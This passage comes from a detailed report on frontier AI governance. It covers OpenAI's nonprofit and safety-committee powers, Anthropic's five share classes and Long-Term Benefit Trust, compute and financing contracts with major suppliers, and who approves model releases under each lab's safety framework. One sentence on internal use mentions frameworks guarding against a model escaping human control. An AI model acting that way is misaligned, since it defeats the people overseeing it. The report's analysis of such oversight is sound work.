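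Weissman's point is now harder to defend in full. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to models, and had delayed others by asking for more information. But he also said that the committee had met no pushback. The delays are evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives, but they don't show who would win if Altman and the company's directors badly wanted to release a model that the committee opposed.

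The committee's limited resources also weaken it. By early September, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. A part-time committee without its own staff has to rely on information from the people it supervises, and Aghion and Tirole expect subordinates to gain real authority in this situation. Kolter's and Christiano's access to the company's meetings reduces this reliance but can't replace technical staff.

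Directors who aren't OpenAI employees can still have business ties to it. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. D'Angelo and Altman both owned shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner, and Vélez's and Vince's companies are OpenAI customers. These ties don't prove that any director put private interests first, but they make it less likely that the nine directors would treat a conflict between the mission and the company's revenue as a matter for the Foundation alone.

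Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the original plan, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 proposal. That proposal would have given the nonprofit only a minority shareholder's power over the company, without the mission-only rule or the committee's veto. The nonprofit's reported stake would have been about $30 billion instead of $130 billion. The nonprofit still has much less power than it did from 2019 to 2025, when it managed the whole business and OpenAI had reserved artificial general intelligence for it to govern. Now it can veto safety decisions and choose directors, but it has no general right to run the company.

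The critics are right that the Class N stock doesn't make the Foundation an independent overseer. The stock gives the Foundation the formal right to choose OpenAI's board, but as long as nine directors sit on both boards, OpenAI's directors in effect choose themselves. The committee's power to halt a release is a more credible check, because using it doesn't require directors to vote themselves out of office.

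### A public offering

When OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, it had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Later that month, Quartz, citing The New York Times, reported that OpenAI was leaning toward waiting until 2027 to list at a $1 trillion valuation. Altman has since told employees to expect an offering "within the next year", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He also suggested there might be good reasons to stay private while AI changes the world in surprising ways.

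Because the filing is confidential, outsiders cannot check what rights new shareholders would get. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N stock and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to make the company fully disclose the risks of its structure. If the Foundation kept its sole right to elect directors, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company under exchange rules, but its agreement with California would still require a majority of independent directors.

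A stock market listing wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control. New investors could buy most of the company's equity without gaining the right to appoint any directors. To give them that right, the company would need the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice. The nine directors who sit on both boards would have enough votes to give that approval.

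## Who appoints the board at Anthropic

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the seven co-founders control the election of the other three through a company called Founder LLC. Because the trustees are separate from the board, Anthropic avoids the overlap that lets OpenAI's directors in effect choose themselves. But the trustees' powers are narrower than the OpenAI Foundation's. They have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy and influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

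### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has had five classes of common stock since its public offering in November 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus dated November 17, and on *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus. "General votes" are votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole.

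| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
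| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Public investors can buy only Class A shares. They bought 1.127 billion of them in the offering for about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic. Class A holders normally can't decide a shareholder vote, even if they all vote the same way.

Anthropic's Class N stock does not give its holders control of the board, unlike OpenAI's stock of the same name. Amazon, with 14.6% of Anthropic's stock, and Google, with 13.4%, both hold Class N, so any leverage they have comes from their contracts. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering, including Google, also received Class N. These shares generally become Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a large sale by Amazon would spread the 49.9% over more shares but would not change the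 founders' 50.1%.

### The founders' vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can direct the Class F vote (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member and has no say in that vote.

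The founders' voting power doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an account of the October draft. Together, the seven own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of general votes. At Alphabet, by contrast, the founders lose votes when they sell Class B shares.

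If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a shareholder resolution, three oppose it and the seventh abstains. If a fraction *x* of the Class A votes supports the resolution, its total support is

0.499*x* + 0.501*x* = *x*.

If the founders deadlock, the decision therefore goes to the Class A shareholders, who include the founders in their personal capacity. Dario Amodei could have some extra votes there, because he holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares owned by two charities, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

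The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so five would have to leave before the group lost its majority of general votes. A majority of the remaining founders decides how those votes are cast, so fewer people control them as members leave. If only three remained, two could direct 50.1% of the general votes.

If the founders' power to choose three directors lapsed, Class A shareholders would elect those directors instead. The trust would keep its four seats, because Class T has no expiration date. The founders' power should end with their own generation, unlike Musk's ten-vote shares at SpaceX, which can pass to his heirs.

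### The trustees

The trust has five positions, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Lichtenberg lists four trustees as of October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July
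- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

Trustees elect new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. A majority is three votes, whether it is counted from the four serving trustees or from all five positions. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Anthropic has said that trustees are selected "in consultation with" the company. By that description, management can object but has no vote.

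The November draft describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety research. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The lack of safety expertise is a weakness, though it would be a bigger one on a committee that vets models. The trustees mainly need to judge people, but they also need to recognize when their directors are missing a technical danger. For that they depend on what Anthropic tells them or on outside advice.

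The trust's legal form also means that fewer outsiders can hold the trustees accountable. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this trust is instead a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Its trustees therefore serve a goal rather than particular people, and who can enforce that goal in court depends largely on the trust agreement. The goal is a compromise, because the trust exists to help ensure that Anthropic balances its duties as a public benefit corporation, which include returns for shareholders.

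### What the trust's directors can do

Delaware's default rules let four directors on a full board of seven decide most questions. The trust's four directors could therefore dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive or hold back a model, if they voted together and Anthropic's own rules required no larger majority. The trustees couldn't order them to do so. A director owes duties to the company and its mission, and may honestly conclude that the trustees are wrong. The trustees could then remove that director and elect another, but this would take time.

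The trustees also couldn't remove Amodei from the board while he held a seat that the founders control. If he lost his job as chief executive, he could still vote as a director and help direct the Class F share. The founders can't use their general votes to remove the trust's directors without cause. A merger or a new charter generally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors and the founders can each block the other. Shareholders at Meta and SpaceX have no body like the trust between them and their founder.

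According to Zinner's chart of the final prospectus, filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If someone outside the trust could withhold that approval indefinitely, the trustees could fill only three seats on their own, the same number as the founders. The trust's majority would then depend on whoever gives the approval.

The trustees also need to learn of important plans in time to respond. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the charter in force before the offering required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice is weaker than the OpenAI Foundation's approval rights, because the trustees would still have to persuade or replace directors to stop a plan.

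### One empty seat

The trust gained its board majority slowly. In 2023, the plan was for the trust to elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The board later grew to seven, and according to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026. On April 14 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority for the first time. The majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps, a software executive the trust had also appointed, resigned.

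The seat was still empty on October 7, when loops described the board. The trust had chosen three of the six directors: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, by process of elimination, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

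If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a new model and the other three had voted against, Amodei would have broken the tie and the model would have gone ahead. With a fourth trust director in favor, the delay would have passed 4–3. In a vote to dismiss Amodei, his conflict of interest would presumably have stopped him from using the tie-break, but the motion would still have failed because three votes out of six aren't a majority.

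For more than four months, the trust had the right to appoint a board majority but had not done so. Nobody had taken that right away, and the trustees may simply have been searching carefully for a good candidate. But anyone who had read only the charter would have thought the trustees had more control than they did.

Anthropic adopted a new charter for the offering, so the old tie-break may no longer apply. The new charter also ended the investors' separate seat. The general vote now elects all three directors that the trust doesn't elect, which means the founders choose them. The final prospectus gives the trust the right to elect four directors, but that doesn't show that all four seats are filled. The vacant trustee position doesn't directly affect the number of directors.

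An empty trust seat would still help management even if the tie-break no longer exists, because a 3–3 vote defeats a motion. If managers can release a model on their own authority, directors who want to stop them must pass a motion, and a tie leaves the managers free to continue. The founders would benefit less if a release needed the board's approval, because a tie would then block it.

### Who can overrule the trust

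Anthropic's original design for the trust let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to increase as the trust gained power. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described a "kill switch" available to a supermajority of Anthropic's investors.

The pre-offering charter contained no such provision, according to loops. It allowed Class T to become ordinary common stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other share classes agreed. Any way of overruling the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

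The founders' 50.1% is not enough to strip the trust of its board seats through an ordinary charter amendment. Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, and the trust holds all of Class T. The founders would therefore need the trustees' consent, unless the charter or the trust agreement provided another way to remove the seats.

In his summary of the October draft, Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". They would probably do so through Class E, the employees' voting stock. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a planned employee class with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and the November draft confines Class E to "certain limited matters". Both descriptions are compatible with Mowshowitz's reading,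 but neither confirms it.

They also leave out the most important details: how many founders would have to agree, what fraction of the employees' votes they would need, and whether Class A shareholders would have a say. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, which suggests a high bar but doesn't specify it. The details have to come from the final charter and the trust agreement. Until someone checks those documents, the claim that founders and employees can overrule the trust is one reader's interpretation of a draft.

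If Mowshowitz is right, the offering changed who can threaten the trust. The earlier worry was that large investors would remove the trustees to protect their returns. Now the threat could come from the founders and the staff who work for them. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so the voters would mostly be people whose careers depend on Anthropic's management. But many may have joined because of the company's mission, and the founders couldn't take their support for granted. An employee vote could protect the trustees from a founder who wanted to remove them for commercial reasons.

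### Which agreements are public

Until October 2026, outsiders had to guess at much of this because the trust agreement, the investors' rights agreement and a voting agreement that the trust was party to were all private. The voting agreement particularly concerned loops, who thought it might oblige the trust to appoint certain directors.

Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement with its October 26 filing. Rijo's list of the exhibits doesn't include the old voting agreement under that name. Companies usually end such agreements when they list their shares, so its terms may no longer matter, but they could help explain how the trust chose its earlier directors. Anthropic also redacted large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets attached to Google's funding.

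### How strong a check the trust is

Anthropic argues that public benefit status alone doesn't make directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to side with it. The trust is meant to do both, because directors who want to keep their seats have to satisfy trustees, who gain nothing when the share price rises. The 2023 Harvard forum article, by lawyers who had advised Anthropic on the design, argued for increasing the trust's power in stages.

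Critics responded in 2024 that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, that outsiders couldn't read its terms, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could act against shareholders' wishes. Publishing the trust agreement has largely answered the complaint about secrecy, but it can't answer the last complaint, which depends on how trustees and managers would behave in a real dispute. The critics' case has also weakened in one respect, because the trust is no longer limited to electing a minority of the board, as it was in 2024.

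Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He added that the founders had helped select the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or compromise the trust's independence. Only Shah remains of those first five, and another, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The founders' direct influence has therefore declined, though each group of trustees chooses its successors and will probably look for people like themselves.

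In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a November podcast, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The trust has one clear advantage here because its members own no stock, so they would personally lose nothing if a delay wiped out a tenth of Anthropic's market value. The founders and many employees would lose a great deal, at least until the founders give away most of their shares. If those two groups can overrule the trustees, the trust is most vulnerable in the disputes Anthropic created it to handle.

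## What partners and investors can block by contract

Microsoft appoints none of OpenAI's directors, and Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes on general matters. But all three supply computing power that these developers need, under contracts that give the partners rights their shares don't. Most of the publicly known rights let a partner collect or withhold money, and very few let it block a decision.

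### Veto and bargaining strength

A partner has a veto when a contract forbids the developer to take a particular step without the partner's consent. Exclusive access to models works similarly, because the developer can't sell them through anyone else unless the partner agrees. A contractual veto is usually weaker than one in a company's charter. If the developer breaks the contract, a court may award the partner money instead of ordering the developer to comply, so the developer can sometimes take the forbidden step if it is willing to pay damages.

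Bargaining strength is the ability to discourage a decision without the right to forbid it. A supplier can offer scarce chips to other customers first. An investor who pays in stages can withhold the next installment until the developer reaches a target. Either can decline to renew a contract. In November 2023 Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could offer jobs to Altman and his staff. Such pressure works only if giving in would hurt the developer less than losing the partner, and if the partner can manage without the developer.

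One rough measure of this dependence is the amount the developer would lose each month if the partner withdrew, multiplied by the number of months needed to replace it. By this measure, losing a tenth of its computing power for two years is a larger loss for a developer than losing half of it for one month, because the first adds up to 2.4 months' worth of computing and the second to only half a month's worth.

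### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026. Under the October terms, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032, according to Transformer, and OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

The October terms also changed what would happen if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Previously, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access by declaring, on its own, that it had reached AGI. The new terms required an independent expert panel to verify any such declaration. Even after verification, Microsoft would keep access to the models, including the AGI itself. It would lose only its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20%, and its access to unreleased research, which would otherwise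 last until 2030.

The April changes mostly loosened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could serve its products through any cloud provider. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, and Quartz (2026) gives the rate as 20%. Reaching AGI no longer affects these payments. The companies did not mention the expert panel or the access to unreleased research, so it is unclear whether those terms still apply.

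Microsoft's closest thing to a veto over OpenAI is a requirement that OpenAI launch its products on Azure before any other cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide the features they need. Read literally, the exception applies only if both conditions hold, so OpenAI might have to wait if Microsoft can't yet support a product but wants to. But the announcement sets no minimum head start for Azure, and the requirement doesn't let Microsoft block a launch outright.

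Microsoft has little formal power over the other major decisions at OpenAI. It can't dismiss Altman or stop OpenAI from buying computing power elsewhere. If each ordinary share carries one vote, Microsoft can't defeat a merger or a new charter with its stake of about 27% unless other shareholders with nearly as many votes join it. The joint statement gives Microsoft no right to approve any of these decisions, but it is only a summary, and the full contract may give Microsoft more rights.

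The license also protects Microsoft in a dispute with OpenAI, because OpenAI couldn't simply revoke Microsoft's access to its models before the end of 2032. It is less clear whether OpenAI could withhold a finished model from Microsoft because the Safety and Security Committee had halted its release.

### Amazon, Google and Broadcom at Anthropic

Much more is known about Anthropic's contracts because it had to describe them to investors before its public offering. The commitments in the table come from the amended filing of November 2, 2026, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The other terms come from the October filing, which is examined in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). SpaceXAI is the SpaceX subsidiary that rents computing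 power to Anthropic.

| Partner | Anthropic's commitment | When Anthropic can leave early | Further financing after the offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't remedy it | Up to $10 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same | Up to $15 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same; also for any capacity it fails to deliver | None reported |
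| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Not reported | Up to $42 billion, for rent only |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after a minimum period ending in early 2027 | None reported |

Anthropic owes the three minimums, $276.2 billion in total, even if it doesn't use the capacity. The SpaceXAI figure is a ceiling, and Anthropic would pay much less if either company canceled early, so adding up the whole column would overstate what Anthropic must pay.

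These terms restrict Anthropic's freedom to leave, but none gives a supplier a say in what Anthropic trains or releases. The redacted parts of the contracts include chip prices, the capacity units for Amazon's funding, and Google's revenue targets. They are unlikely to contain a veto over releases, because securities rules, as Rijo notes, let a company redact only confidential information that is not material, and such a veto would surely matter to investors.

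The financing conditions give Google and Amazon bargaining power. Anthropic can ask for Google's money until December 2030, but Google can defer some of it if Anthropic misses targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has always exceeded them. Access to Google's money also depends on conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies. Amazon's money becomes available in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon's commitment expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to an Amazon quarterly report quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the November offering counts as one, the deadline is May 2029.

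Broadcom finances Anthropic by accepting notes, a form of debt, in place of the quarterly rent on its equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt. Notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. The higher rate penalizes Anthropic but doesn't give Broadcom control over Anthropic's decisions.

The threat to withhold funding is now fairly weak. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private share sale alongside it. The $25 billion still available from Google and Amazon is about a tenth of that total. Google reduced its conditional funding from $20 billion to $10 billion by buying about $10 billion of shares in the private sale, so Anthropic now has that money without meeting any more targets.

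### If a partner withdrew next month

The reported contracts include amounts and dates but not how long moving work elsewhere would take, so the replacement times here are rough estimates.

If Microsoft withdrew as OpenAI's primary cloud partner, OpenAI's products on Azure would stop or slow down until it moved them. OpenAI could move some of them elsewhere, because it made a deal in 2025 to run services on Google's cloud and plans to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). The most important services might move within weeks, but replacing everything would probably take a year or more, given the scale. Withdrawing would also hurt Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter ending in September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft would lose much of that income and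 reduce the value of its own stake in OpenAI.

At Anthropic, an Amazon withdrawal would interrupt research and sales. Amazon's cloud business was still Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner in May 2026, according to an announcement published by the investor GIC (2026). Anthropic also pays fees to cloud companies, including Amazon, on nearly half of its sales. Customers could switch fairly quickly, because Google and Microsoft sell the same models, but computing power would take longer to replace. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to four families of chips. The software makes it easier to move work to other chips, but Anthropic would still need to find spare ones.

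A Google withdrawal would damage Anthropic's plans more than its current operations. Anthropic would lose the Google capacity it uses today, but the multiple gigawatts of new capacity it agreed to buy in April will not start coming online until 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Google designs the chips (TPUs) and owns the software that runs on them. Replacing several gigawatts of planned capacity would probably take years, even for a company with Anthropic's cash.

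Anthropic could replace Broadcom's financing immediately by paying the rent in cash, but replacing its chip work would be harder. Broadcom turns Google's TPU design into a layout that a factory can produce, according to Tom's Hardware, and moving that work to another company could delay new chips by a year or more. But Broadcom can hardly afford to leave. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's average yearly commitment equals about 39% of Broadcom's revenue. The equivalent figures are 4.1% for Google's parent Alphabet and 1.5% for Amazon.

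Of Anthropic's computing suppliers, SpaceXAI can leave most easily. The minimum periods in their two agreements end in January and March 2027, and either side can then cancel on 90 days' notice. If notice can't be given before those periods end, SpaceX could end supply under one agreement in April and the other in June. Once SpaceXAI delivers all the agreed capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined, though actual spending may be higher. If SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic would have only months to replace SpaceXAI's computing power. Musk controls that supply and also controls Anthropic's competitor xAI. But SpaceX has a strong reason to continue, because Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 63% of SpaceX's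 revenue.

### Whether suppliers are the real controllers

Some evidence supports the idea that whoever supplies the money and chips is really in charge. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also competitors and could put their own computing needs first. It also describes Broadcom's loan as a potential conflict of interest, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

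The contracts can also influence decisions without anyone issuing a threat. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. If its directors held back a new model for six months of safety testing, Anthropic would still owe this money while losing some of the revenue meant to cover it to competitors. Google could also defer money if Anthropic then missed a target. Anthropic has enough cash to survive such a delay, but every month would be costly. The commitments therefore give its directors a financial reason to release models quickly.

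The strongest evidence against the idea that Microsoft controls OpenAI comes from a dispute over Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In February 2026, while Microsoft still had that right, OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Amazon also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted at a challenge but took no legal action. Two months later, Microsoft gave up exclusivity, which gave OpenAI the freedom it wanted, and got better financial terms. This looks more like a bargain between two strong companies than an owner giving orders.

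Adding suppliers has also reduced each developer's dependence on any one of them, but both developers still rely on the small group of companies that can supply computing power on this scale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have cloud or chip deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Broadcom works on chips for both. These suppliers compete with each other, which limits what any one of them can demand. As Zinner points out, the fact that they have contract rights doesn't show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. On current evidence, suppliers strongly influence how fast the two developers can grow and at what cost, but there is little sign that they choose the developers' leaders or decide which models to release.

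The size of an investment is an especially poor guide to how much control the investor has. Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors, yet its shares carry no general voting rights. SpaceX was not among the suppliers that bought Anthropic shares in November, but it may soon be able to withdraw more computing power at shorter notice than Amazon can. A large investment can even weaken a supplier's threat to withdraw computing power. If Amazon cut Anthropic off to win a dispute, it would damage its own stake, which is worth more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to pay it.

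## Who signs off on releasing a model

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, one or two executives normally decide whether to release a new model. Google DeepMind and xAI don't say who decides. Each company's rules are in its safety framework, a written policy. It covers how the company tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and how it chooses the protections a model needs before release.

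### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff test each new frontier model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. If a model reaches the "High" level, where it could significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, the group also judges whether the planned protections are good enough. It can ask for more tests or recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger protections.

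The group's advice isn't binding. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision, as Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even after he approves it, under the powers OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general. The advisory group does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

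OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the level at which a model could create entirely new routes to severe harm. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI published an article on critical capabilities on September 1, 2026, so a newer version of the framework may exist.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI published it on May 28, 2026, the company said the older *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The advisory group, several senior managers or the executive leadership can propose changes to the new document. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight".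 OpenAI doesn't identify who gives final approval, and this procedure doesn't cover the *Preparedness Framework*.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's release rules are mostly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Stokel-Walker couldn't readily find them in the company's prospectus. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release that depends on it can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards. The policy has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

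Managers can therefore usually release a model without a board vote, and that is when an empty trust seat on the board helps them.

The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. For example, managers might argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because other companies already sell similar ones. The requirement gives the trustees a direct veto, which they don't get from their right to elect directors. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may get to decide whether the trustees have a veto in a particular case.

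Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, but the policy doesn't expressly require the same approval steps for that analysis as for a Risk Report. The clearest rule for a release between reports is that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions.

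### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Meta's release rules are in the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced on April 8 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level, based on tests of a version without safety protections. One clause lets either of them approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The difference may not matter much, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director and could presumably reverse the director's approval.

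Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, allows the release of a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't identify that function. It may be Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), approves model releases, but the forum's name doesn't show who sits on it or who settles disagreements.

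The framework that xAI (2026) adopted on June 30 mentions a "final decision" on whether a risk is acceptable, without identifying who makes it. xAI assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but doesn't identify them either.

| Developer and version | Assesses risk | Recommends | Decides | Can halt the release | Can change the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Staff and Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Safety and Security Committee | May 2026 document: legal department runs the process; final approver not named |
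| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts | Not named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board or trust, by refusing approval, if the case depends heavily on competitors | Board, after consulting the trust |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Not named | Not named | Not named ("governance function") | Not named | Not named ("corporate governance bodies" review changes) |
| Meta, April 2026 | Director of Alignment and Risk, with other staff | Not named | Chief AI Officer; by one clause, the director | Not named | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer |
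| xAI, June 2026 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Where the table has "Not named", the decision goes through the ordinary chain of command, which leads to Sundar Pichai at Google and Elon Musk at xAI. Boards also keep their general power over management, whether or not a safety framework mentions it.

The table has no column for appeals because the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have published for employees only let them report suspected violations of the company's framework. A release that followed every step isn't a violation, even if an employee thinks it is reckless. At Meta, the recipients of these reports include the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who may have made the decision in question. Anthropic gives staff more than one possible recipient, and at least one must be a director if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling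 Officer.

### Use inside the company

A developer can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the sign-off rules apply less consistently to internal use. OpenAI's framework covers AI agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance on existing capabilities. Google DeepMind requires approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, when the concern is that a model might escape human control or speed up AI development. If the concern is misuse, it requires approval only for external releases.

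If Anthropic determines that a model it already uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone doesn't count as deployment.

### Who gets the information, and when

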